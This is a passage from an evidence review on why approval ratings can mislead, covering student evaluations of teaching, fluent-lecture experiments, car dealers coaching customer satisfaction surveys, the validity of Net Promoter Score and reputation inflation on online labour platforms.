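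Suppose every student scores 24 out of 30 with test preparation. With real teaching, a strong student scores 29 and minds the extra work as much as losing 2 marks. That leaves the equivalent of 27, so she prefers real teaching. A weak student scores 25 but minds the extra work as much as losing 4 marks, which leaves 21. He prefers test preparation, even though it gets him a lower grade and he may learn less.

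If this is right, students should punish effective teachers less in classes with many strong students. In the quarter of classes with the most high scorers on the entrance test, the coefficient for overall quality was −0.14, compared with −0.50 for all classes. This fits the model, but the result rests on 56 classes, and the draft reports a standard error of zero, which can't be right. The coefficient also showed no sign of shrinking until the researchers restricted the sample to that top quarter. Because the questionnaires were anonymous, nobody knows whether the weaker students in each class gave the low ratings.

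Braga and colleagues also used the weather to test whether students' mood on the day affects their ratings. Rain lowered the rating for overall quality by about 0.9 points out of 10, roughly one standard deviation, and warmer weather raised it. But fog raised it by 0.7 points, which doesn't fit the idea that bad weather lowers ratings by spoiling students' mood. Because all the questionnaires came from a few weeks of the year, the weather estimates may partly reflect other differences between those days.

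### Other studies of later performance

Weinberg, Hashimoto and Fleisher's *Evaluating Teaching in Higher Education* (2009) followed economics students into later courses and found no relationship between teachers' ratings and students' later grades after accounting for current grades. Students chose their own teachers, so the best students may have picked the best teachers. Braga and colleagues cite the study as evidence that students generally don't know how valuable the material they have just learned will be.

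*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, a 2021 working paper by Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, examines the US Naval Academy, which also assigns students to teachers at random. Teachers who raised their students' scores on a common final exam also raised those students' results in the next course. Teachers who gave easy grades on the work they marked themselves harmed their students' later results, and the harm was worst with teachers whom students liked and considered easy. These findings support the suspicion of popular teachers but contradict the idea that good exam results come at the expense of later learning.

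Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, reviewed the studies then available and described the same reversal. They suggest that making a course difficult in productive ways may lower ratings while improving learning. They recommend that universities stop using student ratings as the sole measure of teaching, not that they abandon them. Sangwa and Nsabiyumva's preprint put the average correlation close to zero. Overall, there is good evidence that ratings are a poor guide to later performance, but weaker evidence that students of higher-rated teachers do worse later.

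### Four explanations for the reversal

Lenient marking can't explain much of the result at the Air Force Academy, because teachers marked the calculus exam jointly, but it could have raised both grades and ratings at Bocconi. Students there filled in the questionnaires before getting their grades, but they may have heard from older students which teachers marked generously.

Teaching to the test could explain the findings at both the Air Force Academy and Bocconi. Air Force Academy teachers saw the exam in advance, and newer ones may have kept to the material it covered while experienced ones taught more broadly. But Carrell and West were speculating, because they had no record of what happened in class. At Bocconi, grades varied more in the classes of effective teachers, as the model predicts if test preparation gives everyone a similar grade. The Naval Academy results are evidence against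 this explanation, because teachers who merely drilled their students for the common exam shouldn't have improved their results in the next course.

Popular teachers may also have demanded less work. All the teachers of a course had the same syllabus, but some could still have pushed their students harder. Neither study measured how many hours students worked. Students at Bocconi reported whether the amount of material was realistic, and their answers had no clear relationship with their teachers' effectiveness, but a realistic amount can still require hard work.

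The remaining possibility is that students changed their effort afterwards. Students who found calculus easy with a popular teacher may relax in the next course, while those who got a bad grade may work harder to make up for it. The popular teacher would then have taught just as much, and the later grades would understate it. Braga and colleagues tested this by adjusting for students' average grades in all their previous courses. The adjustment barely changed the ranking of teachers, which makes a simple rebound after bad grades less likely. It doesn't rule out overconfidence, which is close to Insler and colleagues' suspicion that easy grades at the Naval Academy misled students about how hard the subject was.

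Carrell and West can therefore largely rule out lenient marking, and Braga and colleagues have some evidence against a rebound, but neither study can separate the effects of teaching to the test from those of a lighter workload. Records of how teachers spent their lectures and how long students studied would help separate the two.

### Lenient grades and better ratings

A teacher who wants better ratings can give higher grades without changing the teaching. *Student evaluations of teaching and the development of a comprehensive measure*, a 2022 paper on medical schools, cites work by Stroebe and others linking easier courses and assessments to higher ratings. Such links could also reflect real learning, but Braga and colleagues mention a 1999 study by Krautmann and Sander in which teachers who gave higher grades got better ratings even when their students had learned the same amount.

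Stronger evidence comes from Wellesley College in Massachusetts, which capped the average grade in most of its lower-level courses at a B+ in 2004. The cap forced many humanities and social science departments to lower their grades, but it made little difference in economics and the sciences, which already graded more strictly. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana could therefore compare how ratings changed in the two groups in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (2014).

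Teachers' ratings fell in the departments that had to lower their grades, relative to the other departments. The college had changed the grading rules, not the teaching, so this is good evidence that grades themselves affect ratings. Fewer students enrolled in the affected departments afterwards, so some of the fall could come from a change in who was giving the ratings.

The cap shows that lenient grading raises teachers' ratings, but not how many teachers grade leniently for that reason. One anecdote comes from Bocconi, where teachers of the core statistics course normally mark another class's papers, chosen at random. In the one year when they marked their own class's papers, average grades rose substantially. The teachers may have wanted better ratings, or felt sorry for students they knew.

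### Whether rewarding ratings made teaching worse

According to the public radio station WUTC (2014), Michele Pellizzari, one of the Bocconi researchers, has claimed that course evaluations may measure the opposite of good teaching and so encourage bad teaching. His study supports the first part of that claim, at least weakly. The second part is a prediction about how teachers respond to rewards, which neither his study nor Carrell and West's tested. Both studies compared teachers working under the same rules, rather than students' later achievement before and after a university gave ratings more weight.

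Rewarding ratings could do harm even if no teacher changed how they taught, because the university would be choosing the wrong people. Braga and colleagues' model works this way because it treats each teacher's style as fixed. Suppose a university keeps only the teachers with above-average ratings, and the correlation between ratings and later value added is −0.31, as at the Air Force Academy. If ratings follow a bell curve, those teachers' ratings average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so their later value added would be about 0.25 standard deviations below average (0.8 × 0.31). If one standard deviation of teacher quality changes student achievement by 0.05 standard deviations, their students' later results would fall by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is too little to notice.

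The loss could be larger if teachers also changed their teaching to avoid dismissal, or if they differed more than they do at a military academy with a common syllabus and exam. In most university courses, teachers write their own syllabus and set and mark their own exams, which gives them many more ways to please students. This freedom also makes value added hard to measure, so the best evidence comes from a few selective institutions where teachers have unusually little room to respond to ratings.

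## Fluent and expressive lecturing: feeling taught without learning more

A student who only wants to learn can still misjudge a lecture. A lecturer creates an impression of quality when an aspect of delivery, such as confidence or humour, raises both the rating and the students' sense of having learned. This differs from flattery, which pleases people with praise or agreement, and from request fulfilment, where a patient who wanted an antibiotic and got one is right about having got it. Students misled by an impression of quality sincerely but wrongly believe that they learned what they wanted to learn.

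Researchers can test this by filming a lecture twice and changing only the delivery. In most of these experiments, delivery has a large effect on ratings. The results are mixed on whether it misleads students about how much they learned, and in some experiments students learned more from the livelier lecture.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired a Hollywood actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" under the name of Dr. Myron L. Fox. The actor knew nothing about the subject and worked from a five-page popular article. The researchers coached him to fill the hour with contradictions, made-up words and irrelevant jokes. Armstrong (1980) reports that 55 people, including psychiatrists, social workers and educators, heard the talk over three occasions. They found it clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense.

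The study had no control group, so we don't know how the same people would have rated a sensible lecture, or the same nonsense in a monotone. It also didn't test its own hypothesis, which Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* summarises as the idea that an audience could "feel satisfied that they have learned" from a meaningless talk. Ware, who had worked on the original study, concedes with Williams in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974) that the researchers neither asked listeners how much they had learned nor tested them.

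Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study with the original video. They concluded that their results ruled out "educational seduction", the idea that an expressive speaker with nothing to say can make people believe they have learned something significant. The Dr. Fox study still shows that an audience can rate an empty talk favourably. It doesn't show that the audience thought the talk was good teaching, because people can enjoy a talk without thinking it taught them anything.

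### Lively delivery and full content

Ware and Williams ran a better experiment with the same actor. They filmed him giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and he gave each version in both a lively style (enthusiastic, friendly and funny) and a flat one. They replaced the cut teaching points with unrelated stories and circular discussion. They randomly assigned students at Southern Illinois University to watch one of the videos, and 207 of them rated the lecture and took a 26-question test.

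| Teaching points | Rating, lively | Rating, flat | Test score, lively | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

When the actor was lively, cutting most of the content lowered test scores by three correct answers but did not significantly change the ratings. Students rated the lively lecture that covered 4 points at least as highly as the flat one that covered 26.

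But students also did better on the test when the actor was lively. Lively delivery raised the average score by 2.4 questions, while covering 26 points instead of 4 raised it by about 2. If we treat the six videos as six sections of one course, as in a multisection study, the correlation between average rating and average test score is 0.87, twice what Cohen found. The correlation is this strong because liveliness raised both ratings and scores, though Ware and Williams saw the experiment as casting doubt on ratings. The ratings would still be of little use for choosing between lively lecturers who differ in how much they cover.

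Some of the higher scores may reflect effort instead of learning, since Ware and Williams acknowledge that the lively delivery may have made students try harder on the test. Students who saw the lively lecture that covered 4 points got 9.5 questions right, probably more than it could have taught them, so guessing and prior knowledge must account for much of the score.

Later analyses suggest that liveliness helps learning only in some conditions. Philip Abrami pooled ten experiments with this design and found that delivery had a large effect on ratings, while content had little effect on ratings but a large effect on what students learned. Marsh and Ware, in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, compared students with and without an incentive to learn. With an incentive, the condition most like a real class, liveliness affected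 only ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while content affected exam performance and ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. Without an incentive, liveliness affected exam performance and every kind of rating more than content did.

Attention could explain this pattern. Students who need to pass will listen to a dull lecturer, but students with nothing at stake may listen only if the lecturer is interesting. These students would then learn more from a lively lecture, and they would be right to rate it highly.

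### The same script, spoken well and badly

Jokes and stories add material to a lecture, so later experimenters kept the words identical. Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney (2013) showed students a one-minute video of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one version she faced the camera and spoke smoothly, and in the other she hunched over her notes and stumbled. Students rated the fluent version 4.2 out of 5 on average and the halting version 1.5.

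Participants who saw the fluent version predicted that they would remember about twice as much as they did, while the others predicted their scores fairly accurately. The two groups' actual scores did not differ significantly. The fluent version clearly gave an impression of quality, but the lecture was very short. BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) notes that in real life a fumbling lecturer's students might let their minds wander or skip class.

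In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, which deals with how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Students saw the same slides and heard the same script, spoken either fluently or haltingly. They predicted their scores on a 20-question test, then took it after a delay that differed between the three experiments.

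| Time of test | Predicted, fluent | Predicted, halting | Actual, fluent | Actual, halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 62% | 62% | 66% | 65% |
| After 10 minutes | 44% | 48% | 56% | 62% |
| Next day | 63% | 57% | 60% | 52% |

Students rated the fluent instructor as more effective in all three experiments. But their predictions did not differ significantly in any of them, and the next day those who had heard the fluent version remembered more. In the third experiment, Carpenter and colleagues found that students who said they based their prediction on the instructor were overconfident if they had heard the fluent version, but only 12 students fell into this group. Most students said they had relied on other things, such as the difficulty of the material, which is hard to judge from a one-minute video.

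Witherby and Carpenter (2022), in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, used the same recordings in two online experiments with 326 students. Students who heard the fluent version felt they had learned more, by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, but didn't score significantly higher.

Each of these experiments was too small to rule out a modest benefit. When all five experiments that used the 22-minute lecture are pooled, with more weight on the more precise ones, students who saw the fluent version scored about 1.6 percentage points higher on the test (95% interval −1.7 to 5.0). Even 5 points would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation, while fluency raised the instructor's effectiveness ratings by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. There may be a small difference in learning, then, but the ratings exaggerate it. Witherby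 and Carpenter cite one exception to the finding that fluency affects impressions but not learning, *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, by Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020).

Students had some idea of how well they would do. Among those who heard the same version of the 22-minute lecture, predicted and actual scores correlated at between 0.30 and 0.44. But students' ratings of the instructor were a poor guide to which delivery taught more. This matters because universities use ratings to compare instructors.

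### Classes that teach more but feel worse

In these fluency experiments, students usually learned about as much from the smoother lecture as from the halting one. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) found a case in which students preferred the class where they learned less. They randomly assigned 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to two rooms with different instructors. For a class on static equilibrium, students in one room tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. In the other room, the instructor gave a polished lecture and solved the same problems while students filled in the answers. For the next class, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods.

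Both rooms used the same slides and handouts, and the instructors gave the same solutions. After each class, students said how much they had learned, whether they had enjoyed it, how effective the instructor was and whether they wanted all their physics courses taught that way. They then took a 12-question test, written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but their ratings of how much they had learned were 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, an average student in the lecture who switched to the active class would go from the 50th percentile to about the 68th on the test and about the 29th on feeling of learning.

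The researchers think students took the effort of solving problems as a sign that they weren't learning. In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and after the researchers adjusted for this rating, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. This is consistent with fluency causing the feeling, but students may also rate an instructor as effective because they feel they have learned a lot. The test also came straight after class, so it doesn't show which group remembered more later.

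In a similar experiment, reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 146 second-year medical students to an active class or a lecture on one day and the other format on the next. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the active class (interval 0.07 to 0.47), and this time they also felt they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations (0.36 to 0.76).

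Boedeker and colleagues suggest that medical students, who already have a degree, may be better judges of their own learning. But the medical students were also used to working in teams, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, so they may have struggled less than the physics students.

The medical students' feelings did not closely match their learning either. Those in the top half for earlier grades gained almost nothing on the test from the active class (0.05 standard deviations, consistent with no effect), yet they felt they had learned 0.48 standard deviations more. The bottom half did gain, but their feeling of learning was not significantly higher than the top half's. The active class may itself have given the stronger students an impression of quality.

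Ratings can also fail to reflect an improvement. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two versions of a statistics workshop. In one, students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data. In the other, they heard about the experiment and analysed existing data. Students in the active version had more knowledge and confidence but did not give better evaluations. However, only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could have missed a modest difference in evaluations.

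None of these experiments rewarded lecturers for their ratings, so they are evidence about validity, not degradation. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a survey that provides weak evidence of degradation. A third of the instructors who had tried active teaching eventually went back to lecturing, many of them because students complained. If the physics result is typical, some of those instructors gave up a better method because of how it felt to students. But we can't tell from their stated reasons how many would have continued without the complaints, or whether pay and promotion played any part.

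### When the impression misleads

Nearly all these experiments used one or two classes, and students might see through a polished delivery over a whole term. Some of the Harvard researchers' evidence suggests this. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why active learning can feel worse than it is, and by the end over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning's effectiveness had improved. But there was no comparison group, and the instructor had told students what to expect.

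However, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a gap in ratings of whole courses. Among students in classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The comparison was not randomised, so the courses may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a full term doesn't always correct the impression.

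Students may need to see their test results to judge how much they have learned, but in the experiments they gave their ratings before seeing them. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend an early exam so that students can compare how much they feel they have learned with how much they know. Cohen found that ratings followed learning more closely when students already knew their grades. This fits the advice, but it could also be because students reward teachers for good grades. A university could distinguish between these explanations by giving a randomly chosen half of a class their results on an ungraded quiz before the evaluation.

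Knowledge of the subject also seems to help. In the physics experiment, students who already knew more physics judged their learning more accurately, although the evidence for this was only moderate. General education is not enough, since Dr. Fox's listeners were highly educated professionals who apparently didn't know enough game theory to recognise nonsense. Students usually take a course because they don't yet know the subject, so most people who fill in teaching evaluations are poorly equipped to tell a clear explanation from one that only sounds clear.

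## Coached scores and chosen respondents in customer surveys

The students who overrated a fluent lecture were giving their own opinion, but in customer surveys, employees can often manipulate the score by influencing which customers rate them and what answer those customers consider fair.

Most of the known cases involve the Customer Satisfaction Index (CSI), which car makers base on a survey of each dealer's customers. But the dealer meets the buyer before the car maker sends the survey, and fills in the address it goes to.

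### Why a nine counts as a failure

Jones, who worked in car dealerships for 12 years before joining the car-shopping website Edmunds, writes in *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores* that dealerships commonly set their salespeople a customer satisfaction index target of 95% or higher. A salesperson whose monthly average falls short will probably lose a bonus that can exceed a third of total earnings. Jones adds that car makers may also use the scores to set the dealership's own bonus and to decide which dealers get the most popular models.

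Under such a target, even a satisfied customer can cost the salesperson money. If six customers give 95% and a seventh gives 90%, the average is about 94% and the salesperson misses the target. A former sales manager told Jones that it could take 15 perfect surveys to make up for a bad one. That is plausible, since fifteen scores of 100% and one of 20% average 95%.

Some car makers count only the top answer. Tyler Corder, who runs a group of 25 dealerships, complains in WardsAuto's *Dealers Unhappy With Satisfaction Surveys* that dealers get no credit unless the customer ticks "completely satisfied", so even "very satisfied" counts as a failure.

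Targets like these make a single survey valuable. Suppose a salesperson gets $1,000 for an average of at least 95%, and nine customers give 100% while a tenth is about to give 40%. The tenth survey would bring the average down to 94%, so keeping it from being counted is worth $1,000 to the salesperson. If the employer instead paid $10 for each percentage point of the average, excluding that survey would be worth only $60.

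### Between the sale and the score

The simplest way to avoid a bad score is to keep the survey from reaching an unhappy customer. Corder says staff at some dealerships, though not his, deliberately record the wrong address for such customers. He dislikes the surveys and wants car makers to change them, so he has a reason to stress their faults. But Ensing, in *Let me help you with that*, also describes false contact details as one of the most common methods, and says staff can use them to intercept the survey and answer it themselves. Ensing worked for Maritz Research, which ran such surveys for car makers and could check the contact records, but he gives no figures.

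Some dealers go further and refuse to sell to people who seem likely to complain. Reynolds (2025), in *The Almighty Car Dealership Customer Satisfaction Survey*, quotes a manager in Houston who let a buyer go elsewhere because he expected to "get blistered on the survey". The manager was also losing money on the truck, so the survey may not have been his only reason. Jones and Ensing report similar refusals. Such refusals are a small case of degradation as well as score manipulation, because the customer gets no service at all.

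Staff can also choose when to ask. Ensing lists a rise in response rates towards the end of a scoring period as a warning sign, since that is when employees know how many good surveys they still need. Staff can also improve their ratings by asking before the customer leaves. Vivek Astvansh, a business professor, told the Los Angeles Times for *Customer surveys have taken over the world* that a car salesperson had offered him free floor mats in return for a positive rating on an upcoming survey. He found it hard to refuse someone who had just served him.

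Reminders can bias the results too. Reynolds, a former dealer, says that happy buyers often forget the survey by the time it arrives, while unhappy ones always return it. If so, reminding every customer would make the results more representative. But in a Reddit discussion about raising the store's Net Promoter Score (NPS), some employees of the electronics chain Best Buy wrote that they remind only the happiest customers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article by Khadeeja Safdar and Inti Pacheco (reposted in Low, 2019, *Why CEOs Are Embracing 'Net Promoter Score' As A Performance Metric*). Although Best Buy surveyed a random sample of customers, staff could still influence who replied.

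Other Best Buy employees said they got better scores by explaining how the scoring worked or by telling customers that their pay depended on it. Many car buyers get a similar talk before they receive the keys. Adriana Bourgeois, who answered AT&T billing calls at a call-centre company called Teleperformance, told the Los Angeles Times that employees presented a routine rebate as a special favour. Every caller was entitled to the rebate, but this gave them more reason to be grateful for it. This is one former employee's account, and Teleperformance did not respond to the newspaper.

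Sometimes dealership staff fill in the survey themselves. A Kia salesperson, quoted in Consumerist's *Yet Another Car Dealership Begs For Perfect Survey Scores*, said his dealership gave customers free petrol if they let staff complete it. Reynolds knew dealers who paid $25 or more for a perfect survey that they could post themselves. Customers exploit the surveys too, and some told Reynolds they would give him a bad one unless he added a free accessory.

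After the survey comes back, staff may challenge a low score. Brian Wille, who bought a minivan in Tennessee, said customers at his dealership avoid giving three out of five because they don't want the follow-up calls. Some low scores are mistakes. A friend of Reynolds gave him ones throughout, thinking "number one" was best, and a former Best Buy employee said his store was marked down for a customer's bad experience at another branch. But if a company removes scores that its staff successfully dispute, the average will go up even if every dispute is honest, because staff don't dispute high scores they didn't deserve.

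### How many buyers had been coached

These stories show that the practices exist, but not how common they are. The best attempt to measure this is TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007). TrueDelta, a car research website, contacted about 7,000 members of its panel in the United States and Canada and got 1,728 responses about new cars. It asked buyers what the salesperson or manager had said about the car maker's survey, and they could choose more than one answer.

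| What the dealer's staff did | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned the survey | 25% |
| Only mentioned that it would come | 30% |
| Asked to deal with any problems instead of having the buyer report them | 36% |
| Asked for perfect scores, without begging | 28% |
| Begged for perfect scores | 8% |
| Said they would get a bonus only for perfect scores | 9% |
| Asked the buyer to fill in the survey while they watched | 2% |
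| Asked for the blank survey so that they could fill it in | 2% |
| Offered a gift for one of the above | 2% |

About 45% of buyers reported some attempt to influence their answers, but the extreme practices in most of the stories were rare. About 12% of those who completed the car maker's survey admitted giving higher scores because of what the dealer had said, while 3% gave slightly lower ones.

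The sample was self-selected and 93% male. It came from a panel of volunteers who reported on their cars' reliability, and only about a quarter of those contacted responded. People with a grievance may have been keener to take part, which would make coaching look more common than it was. But some buyers may not have realised, or wanted to admit, that a salesperson had influenced them. The survey also can't detect false addresses, because the 16% of respondents who never got the car maker's survey had no way of knowing why.

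Comparisons between brands don't show how well pressuring buyers worked. BMW salespeople asked or begged 63% of buyers for perfect scores, and 67% of BMW buyers gave them. Chrysler salespeople asked or begged only 19%, yet 43% of Chrysler buyers gave them. At Hyundai, begging was more than twice as common as average, but only 29% of buyers gave perfect scores. Hyundai's salespeople may have begged because their scores were already poor. The figures also come from only 42 to 70 responses per brand.

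### When asking for complaints is good service

Ensing and TrueDelta point out that asking buyers to raise problems with the dealer first may be good service. If a buyer complains about a dirty car and the dealer cleans it, the buyer is better off and the dealer has earned a higher score. Ensing therefore counts an approach as manipulation only if it encourages customers to misrepresent their experience or stops the survey from measuring it accurately.

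The same request can do both. One of TrueDelta's respondents found coffee stains on the seat of a new car. The dealer fixed the problem quickly but was annoyed that the buyer also reported it to the car maker. The repair was good service, but if the buyer had told only the dealer, the car maker would not have learned that the dealer had delivered a dirty car.

TrueDelta's figures limit how many of these requests could have been purely good service. Of all buyers, 45% reported some attempt at influence, and 36% said the dealer had asked or begged for perfect scores (28% plus 8%). That leaves at most about 9% whom the dealer asked to raise problems without also requesting perfect scores, so at least three quarters of the buyers in the "raise problems first" group got both requests. Some of those dealers may have fixed the problems, but they were also telling customers how to answer.

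### Raising a Net Promoter Score without improving the service

The effect of these practices on NPS is easy to calculate. Suppose a shop has 100 customers who would all answer a survey honestly. Fifty are promoters (9 or 10), 30 are passives (7 or 8) and 20 are detractors (0 to 6). The score is 50 minus 20, or 30. The staff then leave 10 detractors off the mailing list, persuade 10 passives to answer 9 instead of 8, or do both.

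| | Promoters | Passives | Detractors | Replies | NPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest survey | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 detractors left out | 50 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 44 |
| 10 passives coached | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Both | 60 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 56 |

Leaving out a detractor raises the score slightly more than coaching a passive, because the score is then divided by fewer replies. With 10 detractors missing, the score is (50 − 10) ÷ 90, or 44%. Using both methods raises it to 56%. To reach that score honestly, the shop would have to turn 26 of its 30 passives into promoters. A competitor with better service and an honest score of 50% would rank below the shop.

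The cut-offs also affect which customers employees have most reason to please. Improving a furious customer's answer from 0 to 6 adds nothing to the score, but persuading a contented customer to say 9 instead of 8 adds a full point. Baehre, O'Dwyer and colleagues note in *Customer mindset metrics* (2022) that academics have criticised these cut-offs as arbitrary.

A jump in one shop's score wouldn't necessarily look suspicious either. If the 100 customers were a random sample from a much larger group, the 95% interval around a score of 30 would run from about 15 to 45. A score of 44 could therefore result from leaving out detractors or from luck. In real surveys, most customers also don't reply. The *Journal* article cites an estimate that fewer than 5% answer surveys sent by email, and research finding that NPS tends to be higher when response rates are lower.

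### Whether NPS predicts growth

Fred Reichheld introduced the Net Promoter Score (NPS) in 2003, presenting it as the best predictor of customers' behaviour and a useful predictor of company growth. Colvin reports in *The simple metric that's taking over big business* that two thirds of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, were using it by 2020.

Independent researchers have mostly found that NPS is no better than other survey measures. The *Journal* article describes two studies from 2007, based on thousands of customer interviews, in which NPS didn't correlate with revenue or predict behaviour any better than other measures. A 2015 study of 80,000 customers found that the score did not explain how people divided their spending between brands. Timothy Keiningham, a marketing professor, co-authored all three studies, so they aren't fully independent of each other.

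Bain, which promotes NPS, replied that companies' internal analyses are better than these outside ones. Some companies told the *Journal* that their scores correlated with revenue growth, but none would share the data.

A better reason for caution about the critical studies, as the user-research firm MeasuringU points out, is that two of the three that examined future results didn't use the standard question with its scale from 0 to 10. The one that did, by de Haan and colleagues, found that NPS had a small correlation with customers' later intentions but wasn't the best predictor. In another review of the research, MeasuringU concludes that NPS correlates highly with ordinary satisfaction scores and is sometimes the best predictor of growth. The high correlation also undermines Bain's claim that satisfaction scores don't consistently predict what customers do, since closely correlated measures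 can't differ much in validity.

NPS therefore probably has some validity, about as much as a simple satisfaction question. But researchers who interview customers directly avoid the coaching that happens in shops. Even if their NPS figures predicted growth perfectly, a score that staff collected from coached customers might not.

### Paying executives for the score

Companies had nonetheless begun to base executives' pay on NPS. Safdar and Pacheco found the score in 56 proxy filings (documents US companies send shareholders before a vote) in 2018. American Express, Best Buy and Citigroup listed it among their criteria for executive pay. The research firm Forrester found that half of customer-experience leaders say their companies pay employees for hitting NPS targets, according to the trade publication CX Dive.

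In the *Journal* article, Reichheld called using NPS to set bonuses "completely bogus". In Bain & Company's *The Dubious Argument Against NPS*, he writes that frontline employees' pay should almost never depend on customers' scores, because employees start begging for scores. He told CX Dive that he would make an exception for senior executives if the company compares its score with its competitors'. He gives Delta Air Lines as an example of how to do this, but according to the *Journal*, Delta instead measured its customer service by the improvement in its own NPS.

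Executives seldom meet the customers who fill in the survey, so they have less opportunity to ask them for high scores. But they can choose how the company conducts the survey and when to discuss the results. The *Journal* searched transcripts of earnings calls with investors from 2003 to 2018 and found no executive who said the score had fallen. Executives may just have kept quiet about declines, so this doesn't show that anyone falsified a score. But an investor who relied only on these calls would get much too favorable an impression of the scores.

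There is little evidence on whether paying executives for approval improves service. O'Connell and O'Sullivan (2010), in *The impact of customer satisfaction on CEO bonuses*, found that chief executives of companies with more satisfied customers get larger bonuses. But *CEO compensation, customer satisfaction, and firm value* reports that chief executives' salaries and bonuses had no effect on customer satisfaction or the company's value. That study examined short-term pay in general, not bonuses tied to satisfaction or NPS, so it doesn't settle whether those bonuses work.

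Companies do sometimes use the surveys to make real improvements. Delta said that NPS led it to put nine seats in each row of its Boeing 777s instead of the usual ten. The manager of the Tennessee dealership where Wille bought his minivan told the Los Angeles Times that customers had complained about the shuttle van that took them home during repairs. He paid for Uber rides instead, and customers reported higher satisfaction. A rise in the score can reflect better service even at a company that coaches its customers.

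### Rising ratings on online platforms

Ratings can also rise without coaching if customers know that a low one will hurt someone. Uber drivers with an average of 4.6 stars out of 5 risked losing access to the platform, according to *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018). A driver who got four stars on 40% of trips and five on the rest would average 4.6. Passengers who know this may give five stars for an ordinary ride.

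Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied ratings on a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming. Employers' average rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose on four other platforms, including a home-sharing site. The workers may have improved, or employers may have started giving higher ratings for the same work, which the researchers call reputation inflation.

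Distinguishing between these explanations required a second measure of satisfaction that was less prone to inflation. For ten months the platform had also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. Private scores fell during this period while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly, so employers were, if anything, becoming less satisfied. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars.

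The private scores covered less than a year, so the researchers used the written reviews to study the whole period:

1. They took reviews from a short period early in the data and trained a statistical model to predict the star rating from the words.
2. They applied the model to later reviews, which gave the rating that the same words would have earned under the early standards.
3. They compared this prediction with the actual ratings. The average rating had risen from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the predicted rating had reached only 4.25.
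4. They attributed the gap to inflation. It comes to 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or about 68%.

A simpler comparison is consistent with this. Employers who described the work as "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The 68% estimate could be too low if written praise also became inflated, with employers writing "great" where they used to write "good". It could be too high if satisfied employers came to write more plainly, though the researchers found no evidence of this. The estimate has changed between versions of the paper. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributed at least 35 to 45% of the rise to lower standards, while the abstract of the published version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), says only that inflation accounts for "much" of it. We can be reasonably confident that inflation was substantial, but not that it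 made up exactly two thirds of the rise.

The researchers' explanation is that employers don't like to harm workers. In their model, an employer who has received bad work gives an honest rating only if

*b* > *c* × Δ*w*

where *b* is the satisfaction of telling the truth, Δ*w* is the pay that the worker will lose because of a bad rating, and *c* is the share of that loss that the employer feels, through guilt or fear of retaliation. They argue that inflation feeds on itself. Once most workers have five stars, four stars become a warning to other employers, so an employer who wants to spare the worker has to give five.

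The basic model doesn't fully capture this spiral because it has only two ratings, good and bad. Suppose half of workers do good work 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and employers pay a worker according to the chance of good work. If everyone rates honestly, expected pay is 0.68 after a good rating and 0.32 after a bad one, a difference of 0.36. If nearly everyone gives good ratings regardless, a good rating gives employers no information about the worker and brings only 0.50, so the difference falls to 0.18. The pressure to lie therefore weakens as lying spreads. The spiral requires a scale with more steps, where the meaning of four stars can change.

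In March 2015 the platform announced that it would publish workers' average private scores, updating each average only after five new ratings so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. The private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. Fear of retaliation alone shouldn't have caused the rise, since employers' individual ratings were still hidden. Employers seem to have raised their scores because low ones could now keep workers from getting jobs.

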